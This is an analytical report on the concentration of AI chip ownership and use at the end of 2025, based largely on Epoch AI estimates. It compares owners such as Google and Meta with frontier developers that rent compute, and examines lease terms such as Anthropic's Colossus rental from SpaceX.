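Revisions to the sales data can also change the shares. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed new figures. At 0.66 H100e per chip, the 1.1 million chips removed equal about 0.7 million H100e, nearly a third of Amazon's holdings in the table. Adding them back would raise the five hyperscalers' combined share by only one point, to 72%, so the combined share is more reliable than most of the individual shares.

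A change of one or two points between releases is weak evidence that ownership has changed. Comparing early 2024 with late 2025 within the same release is a better way to look for a trend.

### Indices for the owners

The largest owner has a 25% share, and the five largest together have 71%. The Nakamoto coefficient is 3, because Google, Microsoft and Meta together have 53.5%. It would be 4 if Microsoft had less than 13.5%, but Microsoft's Nvidia chips alone come to about 15%. Even at the low end of the interval for TPUs, the three companies would still have between 51% and 52%.

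The eight named companies contribute 0.124 to the HHI. Chinese companies and unidentified owners hold the other 21.4% of compute. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so none of them should have more than CoreWeave's 4.3%. Even if five owners of about that size held all of the 21.4%, the most concentrated case, the HHI would rise only to 0.133. An HHI of 0.124 to 0.133 corresponds to an effective number of 7.5 to 8.1 owners.

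The rough split has little effect on the HHI, which would be about 0.12 if Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had 11.5% each. Ownership is also far less concentrated than supply, since Nvidia's share of the AI GPU market implies an effective number of sellers below 1.6.

The Gini coefficient is a different matter, as the table shows.

| Who shares the unknown 21.4% | Gini coefficient | HHI | Effective number |
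|---|---|---|---|
| 5 owners, each about as large as CoreWeave | 0.42 | 0.133 | 7.5 |
| 30 equal owners | 0.65 | 0.126 | 8.0 |
| 300 equal owners | 0.77 | 0.124 | 8.1 |
| 300 owners, 5 of whom have almost all of it | 0.98 | 0.133 | 7.5 |

All four rows fit the same data on the large owners and have the same top-five share and Nakamoto coefficient. Going from 30 equal owners to 300 raises the Gini coefficient by 0.12 and slightly lowers the HHI. The last row has the highest Gini coefficient because 295 owners have almost nothing. A precise Gini coefficient for AI chip owners would therefore mostly reflect a guess about neoclouds and Chinese companies.

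Treating each category in the dataset as one owner gives a Gini coefficient of 0.41 and an HHI of 0.15, but these figures are meaningless because they count "Everyone else" as the third-largest owner in the world. Better data on small owners would help with the Gini coefficient, though an analyst would still have to decide whether to include a university with eight GPUs in the population.

### Shared, leased and smuggled chips

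xAI owns Colossus 2 jointly with outside investors, but Epoch AI attributes all of it to xAI for simplicity. At Stargate Abilene, a large data centre in Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all of the computing equipment, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will also have joint owners.

Some of these arrangements use a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that holds one project's assets and debts. A lender that holds a data centre as collateral has no say over daily operations but may be able to seize the equipment if the borrower defaults. Epoch AI advises against using its figures to determine a company's assets in the financial sense.

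These questions will matter more in the data for 2026. Until the end of 2025, Google owned all TPUs and rented some of them to Anthropic. Broadcom then reported $21 billion of TPU orders from Anthropic, and Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026. Later reports suggest a more complicated arrangement. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it closed a first $35 billion tranche for Anthropic in June. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom leases have reached $161.2 billion. If Anthropic is leasing the chips, their legal owner may be a little-known financing company.

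The first gigawatt of this equipment is roughly 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Oracle's estimated holdings at the end of 2025. Adding these chips to the end-2025 list, and assuming 30 unknown owners of equal size, gives an HHI of 0.11 if Anthropic or a single financing company counts as the owner. If Google had bought the same chips and rented them out as before, the HHI would be 0.14, even though the chips could be doing identical work.

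Information on smuggled chips is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls. Official sales of Nvidia chips to China since 2022 total about 400,000 H100e, so smuggling may have supplied more chips than official sales did. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia.

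Including smuggled chips would raise Chinese companies' share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13% and barely change the hyperscalers' share. Most smuggled chips seem to pass through server makers and small Asian cloud companies, so they are already counted in the world total under other owners. Epoch AI has estimated smuggled chips as a separate category since April 2026, but readers have to switch it on in its charts.

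### Sold, running and ageing chips

The figures mostly count chips that vendors have sold, many of which were not yet running. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server maker that still has to assemble the machines and ship them to a data centre. Installation can then take weeks or months. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

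If every company takes equally long to install its chips, the delay may have little effect on the shares. Google's 5 million H100e fall to about 4 million with a one-quarter delay, which is still a quarter of the total. The shares change when one company installs chips faster than another, or when an analyst mixes counts of chips sold with counts of chips running. The figure for xAI comes mostly from chips already running, so it is slightly too low in a list of chips sold. Its 0.55 million H100e are 2.7% of the compute sold but 3.4% of the compute running after a one-quarter delay. Epoch AI estimates both counts for CoreWeave, with 781,000 H100e running and 852,000 owned.

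The count does not include chips that vendors have made but not sold. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales.

Retired chips create the opposite error, because a running total of sales still includes them. This can't have had much effect so far. Sales of new compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and the total stock tripled, which implies that only about 9% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 dated from before 2024. Removing all of it would reduce the total from 20 million H100e to about 18 million, and companies that bought early would lose the most. The error will grow if sales slow and older chips make up more of the total.

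### When peak operations mislead

Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100e most accurate for training, where the speed of arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI has therefore developed a separate index for inference, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

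The choice of measure makes a large difference. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If owners retired few chips, they added about 3.6 times their initial agent capacity and 1.6 times their initial computing capacity. The new chips therefore had about 2.25 times (3.6/1.6) as much agent capacity per H100e as the old ones.

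Suppose two companies own 1 million H100e each, one in chips from the latest year and the other in older chips. Each has 50% of the total peak operations, so the HHI is 0.5. But the company with the newer chips has 69% of the total capacity to run agents, which gives an HHI of 0.57.

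## Who uses the AI chips

OpenAI probably had access to more AI compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, though it owned almost none of it. This is the central estimate in AI Chip Users, a dataset that Epoch AI released on 3 September 2026. The dataset covers five frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), these five had the most compute of any developers. Epoch AI also chose them because it is more familiar with American companies, and the dataset does not yet cover Chinese laboratories.

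A developer's use, in these figures, is the capacity it can call on for research, training and inference, including idle chips.

### From megawatts to chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported data-centre power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100e in three steps.

The model first includes uncertainty about what the gigawatts measure. Technology companies usually quote IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment, but the figures might cover whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI puts the chance that they measure IT power at 90%. If they cover whole buildings, the equipment's power draw is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100e. With allowances for rounding and other errors, the model's median estimate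 of IT power at the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier. It weights the mix by power. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, which need 1,000, the H100s would account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts, Epoch AI would therefore assign 60 to H100s and 40 to A100s.

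Finally, it converts the power for each type of chip into compute. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs 688 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but equals 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt provides 1,211 H100e. The total therefore depends heavily on the mix of chips. With 1,950 megawatts, OpenAI would have 1.34 million H100e if it used only H100s and 2.36 million if it used only GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate for the actual mix is 1.743 million.

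OpenAI's cloud bills, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, provide a separate check on the estimate from power figures. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, it had reached about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 an hour for 8,760 hours a year, that would rent 1.64 million H100e, which is also the median of Epoch AI's own spending model. The two estimates are further apart for the end of 2024, at 506,000 H100e from the bills and 384,000 from the power figures, so the close match a year later may be partly luck.

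### Weaker evidence for the other four

The table shows the estimates for December 2025 that Epoch AI published at the dataset's launch.

| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | A power figure from an OpenAI memo |
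| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | The capacity of its data centres |

The estimate of Anthropic's compute is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor and may be biased, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest ran Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977. The split has little effect on the estimate, since raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers it only from 1.3 million H100e to 1.11 million.

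Anthropic's cloud bill is harder to reconcile with the memo. It was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while the memo puts Anthropic's power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips. Data-centre evidence supports the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, or about 660,000 H100e.

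For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI begins with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69% of them, or 3.42 million, were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business. That half includes running DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses as well as renting chips to outsiders such as Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

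0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46.

Taking 46% of 3.42 million gives about 1.6 million. The interval is so wide because the 35% and the 57% are largely guesses.

The estimate for Meta has the same weakness. About 1.72 million of Meta's H100e were running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half to the laboratory and the rest to the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, a split it calls "vibe-sy". The estimate also includes 0.09 million H100e from chips that Meta may have been renting.

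The estimate for SpaceXAI is the firmest, because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centres. Those data centres had 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI adds 61,000 for other sites and rented capacity, for a total of 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a higher median of 635,000, from a model that includes a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase of Colossus 2 was already running.

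### The same five as users and as owners

The indices in the next table are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's medians. The right-hand column lists what each developer or its parent company owned.

| | Used, million H100e | Owned, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | almost 0 |
| Google DeepMind / Google | 1.583 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | almost 0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs / Meta | 0.996 | 2.3 |
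| SpaceXAI / SpaceX | 0.615 | 0.55 |
| **Gini coefficient** | 0.186 | 0.63 |
| **HHI** | 0.222 | 0.50 |
| **Effective number** | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| **Top share** | 28% | 64% |
| **Nakamoto coefficient** | 2 | 1 |

The five companies are fairly close to equal in how much compute they use. Ownership is about as concentrated as in a market with two equal firms, and OpenAI drops from first place in use to joint last. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic as owning no chips is a good approximation. Even in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

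Renting explains only part of the difference between the two columns. The ownership figures for Google and Meta also include chips that were not yet running and chips used by other parts of the business. Removing each group separately shows how much it contributes.

| What counts | Google | Meta | SpaceX | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips owned | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
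| Chips owned and running | 3.42 | 1.72 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Only those the laboratory uses | 1.58 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Rented chips added | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.74 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Adding rented chips accounts for most of the fall in the Gini coefficient and more than half of the fall in the HHI. The rest comes mainly from leaving out the chips that parent companies use for advertising systems, cloud customers and other purposes.

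These should probably be left out when comparing which laboratory can train the best model, but a comparison of how much compute each company has for its own purposes should include advertising. Google's own uses then come to about 2.3 million H100e, made up of the non-cloud half of its running chips and DeepMind's share of the cloud half. Meta's come to 1.8 million. OpenAI falls to third place, but the Gini coefficient (0.21) and the HHI (0.23) hardly change.

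The HHI of 0.50 describes a hypothetical situation in which the five developers could use only their own or their parent companies' chips, and Google and Meta gave all their chips to their laboratories. It does not measure how concentrated the ownership of AI chips is, either, because the list leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own many of the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic use. For all owners worldwide, the HHI is only 0.12 to 0.13.

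### Adding 95 small developers

Limiting the list to five developers is arbitrary, since many other companies and universities develop AI models. If the list also included 95 developers with 100 H100e each, those 95 would together have 9,500 H100e, or 0.15% of the new total.

The Gini coefficient for use would rise from 0.19 to 0.96, while the HHI would fall only from 0.222 to 0.221. A reader who saw only the change in the Gini coefficient might think a few companies had just taken over the industry.

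Adding the 95 newcomers also makes the difference between using chips and owning them harder to see in the Gini coefficient. If the newcomers own nothing, the coefficient is 0.98 for ownership and 0.96 for use, but the HHI is still more than twice as high for ownership as for use. On a long list, the Gini coefficient is close to 1 whether or not developers can rent chips.

### Which results survive the uncertainty

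The order of the top two is uncertain. If the errors in the estimates are independent and roughly lognormal, there is about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind, and about a 70% chance that Anthropic had more than Meta's laboratory. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, although its interval overlaps Meta's.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025. The errors in the two estimates are also correlated, because both start from power figures that OpenAI supplied. If those figures cover whole buildings, both estimates should fall.

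The indices are affected less than the ranking. Letting all five estimates vary anywhere within their 90% intervals produces these extremes:

| Index for use | Lowest | At the medians | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| HHI | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Top share | 22% | 28% | 44% |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The extremes are unlikely, because several estimates would have to be wrong in particular directions at once. The most concentrated cases have DeepMind at the top of its interval and most of the others at the bottom of theirs. However, changing a single estimate can change the Nakamoto coefficient. Raising only Meta's figure to the top of its interval leaves the two largest users with 49.95% of the total, so the coefficient becomes 3.

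Ownership remains more concentrated than use despite these uncertainties. If Google's holdings were at the bottom of its interval and Meta's at the top, the ownership list would still have a Gini coefficient of 0.59 and an HHI of 0.45, well above the highest values for use. Using the higher estimate for SpaceXAI lowers the Gini coefficient for use only from 0.186 to 0.182.

Concentration among the five also seems to have changed little during 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 give a Gini coefficient of 0.17 and an HHI of 0.22, with DeepMind slightly ahead of OpenAI. The five's combined compute grew about fourfold over the next year. The estimates for 2024 are even rougher than those for 2025, so the small rise in the Gini coefficient is very weak evidence that concentration increased.

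Evidence from 2026 suggests that Anthropic has been catching up. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about 80% of that average, although the two figures may not cover the same costs. SpaceXAI has also grown, and had around 1.1 million H100e by mid-2026, even after its parent rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

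### Models that a cloud partner runs

When a cloud company serves a developer's models to its own customers, Epoch AI uses the developer's accounting to decide whether to count the compute as the developer's. Anthropic pays for the compute behind the Claude models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell, and records all of the revenue as its own, so Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes these chips. Until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute behind its models on Microsoft's cloud and recorded only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI therefore tries to exclude this compute from its estimate for OpenAI, though OpenAI's power figures may include it.

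In 2025, Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of revenue. Epoch AI infers from this that sales through those partners were roughly $1 billion and accounted for about 10% of Anthropic's compute. Microsoft's use of OpenAI models may have needed up to about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

If both developers' totals exclude partner-run models, the Gini coefficient is still 0.19 and the HHI 0.22. If both include them, OpenAI has up to 2.18 million H100e, a third of the total for the five, and a much clearer lead over DeepMind, and both indices rise to 0.23. The case for including the Microsoft chips has weakened since April 2026, when a new agreement ended OpenAI's share of that revenue.

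### Research and customer use

Total compute can also be a poor guide to how much a developer has for building its next model. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between serving customers and research and development (R&D), which includes training. That left about 0.9 million H100e for R&D.

Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to R&D than OpenAI does. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If Anthropic used two thirds of its chips for R&D at the end of 2025, it had about 0.8 million H100e for that work. OpenAI's lead in R&D compute would then be about 10%, compared with 46% for total compute. This comparison is rough because the split comes from a later period and is based on spending, not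 chips.

DeepMind might be ahead of both. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion for 2025 in a category of shared expenses that is mostly AI research. That is nearly 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending. Google also pays less for compute because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for R&D.

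A developer can move chips between research and serving customers, so neither figure is a fixed limit. It can't move chips that a cloud partner runs, which is a good reason to leave them out of a comparison of research capacity.

### Less than half of the world's compute

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reached this conclusion in May 2026, before it had built the full models. The later medians support it, adding up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if chips began operating one quarter after sale.

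With a two-quarter delay and 12 million running, the five developers' share would be 51%. But a longer delay would also mean fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running. With Epoch AI's lower estimates for those two fleets, the five developers' total falls to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The share could still exceed half if several developers were near the top of their intervals.

Epoch AI has not tried to break down the remainder in full. Likely uses include recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics.

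The HHI of 0.22 therefore measures how five developers divide 38% of the world's compute. Those five contribute only about 0.03 to a worldwide HHI of users. If no other user had more compute than OpenAI, the worldwide HHI would be at most 0.10, which is the HHI of ten equal users. OpenAI's share would be about 11%, less than half of Google's share of the chips sold.

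## What renting changes

Anthropic's share is close to zero in an index of owners. In an index of users, the 1.2 million H100e it was using at the end of 2025 are treated as if it owned them outright. Neither treatment is quite right, because a tenant has the right to run its work on certain machines for a certain time, and how close that comes to owning them depends on the contract.

### How rented chips differ from tokens

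| Property | Token in a private wallet | Owned chip | Rented chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the claim lasts | Until the holder transfers it | Until the chip fails or its owner retires it | Until the contract ends or someone cancels it |
| Can the holder sell it? | Yes, within minutes | Yes, but moving it takes time | Usually only with the provider's consent |
| Does the holder have sole use? | Yes | Yes, unless the owner rents it out | Depends on the contract |
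| What happens if it sits idle | Nothing | The owner loses those hours | The tenant loses those hours and often pays anyway |
| Ageing | None | The owner bears it | The owner bears it once the contract ends |
| Who can stop its use | Whoever has the private key | The owner | The provider, as well as the tenant |
| Who gains when prices rise | The holder | The owner | The tenant, until the price changes |

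Owners have a strong reason to rent out idle chips. A chip offers 8,760 hours of work a year, and unlike bitcoin, those hours can't be saved for later. At $2 an hour, an owner who leaves 300,000 H100e idle for a month gives up about $440 million. SpaceX described its rental to Anthropic as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Owners with more chips than they need will tend to rent out the spare ones, so ownership figures will include capacity that other companies use.

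Chips lose value as better ones appear. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Prices can also rise. By May 2026, GPU-hours cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. Suppose a tenant rents 100,000 H100e at a fixed $2 an hour and the market price rises to $2.60. If the contract has years left, the tenant saves about $526 million a year compared with a newcomer. If the owner can cancel on 90 days' notice, the tenant is sure to save only about $130 million before the owner can demand the new price; a token holder keeps the whole gain.

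Renters may also be unable to turn a gain into cash, because standard cloud terms commonly forbid customers to resell what they rent. Large customers can negotiate their own terms, which are often secret.

### Contract forms

On-demand rental involves the least commitment. The customer pays by the hour or less and can stop at any time, but the provider doesn't promise that a machine will be available tomorrow. Cloud companies also sell spare capacity at a discount but can take it back at short notice. An index of users measured on a given day may therefore include chips that some users will not have the next day.

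With reserved capacity, the customer commits to a number of chips for a set term and pays less per hour. Epoch AI uses prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for three-year contracts in August 2025. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year compute. That was about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, but probably less than half of the capacity, since short-term compute costs more.

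The largest contracts run for years and set a minimum payment. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, but it pays only as the three companies deliver that capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Its compute deals last from one to twenty years, Forlini reports. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic could end up paying for chips it no longer needs.

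These sums can't stand in for chips in an index, because they include data centres that may never exist. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $214 billion of Anthropic's roughly $895 billion in commitments of all kinds can be cancelled or depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $214 billion by September 2027.

Renting a dedicated campus comes closest to ownership. Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres for Anthropic, includes the Indiana campus, which provided about 40% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this campus added another 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably also serves Anthropic, but the evidence that Anthropic has sole use of it is weaker.

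Amazon owns the Indiana campus but would struggle to replace Anthropic as its tenant, because the site runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips and Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium. If Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity by power, Anthropic was using about 58% of the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had installed.

Anthropic is also moving towards leasing equipment directly. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the chips for five years. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic will have more say over these sites than over a cloud company's, but it still won't own the chips.

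### The Colossus rental

SpaceX found its Colossus 1 data centre hard to use. When it connected the site to its other data centres, it ran into mismatched chips and delays in passing data, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips and 30,000 of the newer Blackwells. Anthropic planned to use it mainly for inference, which does not need every chip in the building to work on one task. The chips may therefore be worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, but an index measured in H100e gives them the same weight whichever company uses them.

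Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the price on 20 May, when SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public. Willison (2026) quotes a clause from that filing that let either party leave the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus in June added an initial period of three months, and by October the companies had agreed to a much larger deal. The table follows *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares both companies' filings.

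| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity |
| Stated end | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Total if neither side cancels | $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days, either party | 90 days, either party |

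The claim can end well before the totals are paid, because the earliest possible exits are in April and May 2027. Payments from December 2026, when Anthropic expects full delivery, until those exits come to between $12 billion and $19 billion, or 10–15% of the maximum. Either party can cancel the rest.

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had asked for a short deal because it might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He added that any renewal could be at a lower, equal or higher price. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers if the agreements ended, because compute was scarce. This was part of its argument for not filing the contracts. Because they weren't filed, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic may sublet the chips.

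Renting compute at short notice seems to be expensive. The June terms covered about 325,000 chips. If the 100,000 or so outside Colossus 1 were GB200s, the total was slightly more than half a million H100e and the price was a little over $3 per H100e-hour. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. These prices are two to three times what Epoch AI uses for three-year contracts in 2025, though the general rise in prices explains part of the gap.

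Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, also rents chips from SpaceX. It can end the contract on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). If SpaceX missed its September delivery date, Google could also cancel or take fewer chips at a lower fee, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

To see the effect of the Colossus 1 rental alone, we can apply it to the end-2025 estimates and change nothing else. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at about 0.3 million H100e when SpaceX rented it out. Moving that amount from SpaceX's laboratory to Anthropic reduces SpaceX's total from 0.615 million to 0.315 million H100e and raises Anthropic's from 1.190 million to 1.490 million.

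| Index for the five developers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, use | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| HHI, use | 0.222 | 0.236 |
| Effective number, use | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Top share, use | 28% | 28% |
| Nakamoto coefficient, use | 2 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient, ownership | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The ranked-sum formula explains the increase. SpaceX's laboratory, the smallest user, has rank 1, and Anthropic has rank 3 both before and after the rental. Moving 0.3 million H100e from SpaceX's laboratory to Anthropic, two ranks up, adds 0.6 to the ranked sum, so the Gini coefficient rises by 2 × 0.6 / (5 × 6.127), or 0.039. The top share stays the same because OpenAI remains the largest user.

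The result doesn't depend much on the inputs. With a later estimate of about 276,000 H100e for Colossus 1, the Gini coefficient for use rises to 0.222. If SpaceX's laboratory began with 635,000 H100e, the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates, the coefficient rises from 0.182 to 0.221.

Renting can also reduce the concentration of use. If Google had taken 300,000 H100e from DeepMind and rented them to SpaceX's laboratory, the Gini coefficient for use would have fallen from 0.186 to 0.127. The ownership coefficient would again have stayed at 0.63.

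### Is a long lease almost a holding?

A long contract for the sole use of a data centre gives a tenant most of what an owner has. The tenant chooses what runs, keeps competitors off the machines and can plan years ahead. If a chip stays useful for about six years, a five-year lease also covers most of its value, and the owner gets back old equipment. On this view, an index that counts none of the Project Rainier campus as Anthropic's is less accurate than one that counts all of it.

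The owner of rented compute can still cut the tenant off or put its own work first. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reports. The three can also learn about Anthropic's business from the compute it orders. Anthropic's amended prospectus, as Cape Fear Advisors quotes it, also warns that capacity contracted from suppliers that rely on borrowed money "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if their financing fails. Anthropic's $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building.

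These risks mainly affect capacity that does not exist yet or that the owner can take back soon. For chips already running under a long contract, it matters more whether the owner could find another tenant. Amazon would have trouble finding one for a campus full of Trainium2 chips, so carrying out a threat to cut Anthropic off would be costly. SpaceX's Nvidia chips suit almost any AI developer, but SpaceX still has a lot to lose. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. By November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

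The resale limit is harder to answer. A tenant that can't sublet can use the chips only while it has work for them, and under a minimum-payment contract it may have to keep paying after the work runs out. An owner with no work for its chips could sell them.

Even a short lease can provide a lot of compute, though. Over a 90-day notice period, 300,000 H100e provide 648 million chip-hours. The 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, would take 4.6 years to provide the same amount. A tenant that receives notice can still do a great deal of training before the lease ends, but it may not have the compute to serve its customers afterwards.

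### Exchanges, delegated stake and rented mining power

Coins held at an exchange are the most familiar example of how blockchains can separate owners from users. The exchange can freeze withdrawals, much as a cloud company can switch off machines, so it is a good comparison for the power to cut someone off. It is a poor comparison otherwise, because the exchange's customer gains when the coin's price rises and can normally withdraw the coins to a private wallet, while a cloud customer can't take possession of the chips.

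Delegated stake is closer to the Colossus contract. On many blockchains, token holders can assign their tokens' voting weight to a validator, which uses it to help approve transactions and passes most of the rewards back to them. The holders still own the tokens and can withdraw the delegation, often after a waiting period, which is 21 days on the Cosmos Hub. SpaceX likewise keeps its chips, receives payment while Anthropic uses them, and can take them back after 90 days.

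A list of owners would miss both the influence a validator gets from delegated tokens and the compute Anthropic rents. The comparison fails because a validator usually draws on many small delegators and can lose one without much harm, while a developer may depend on two or three cloud companies. Also, unlike chips, delegated tokens don't wear out, and the network loses nothing if they go unused for a day.

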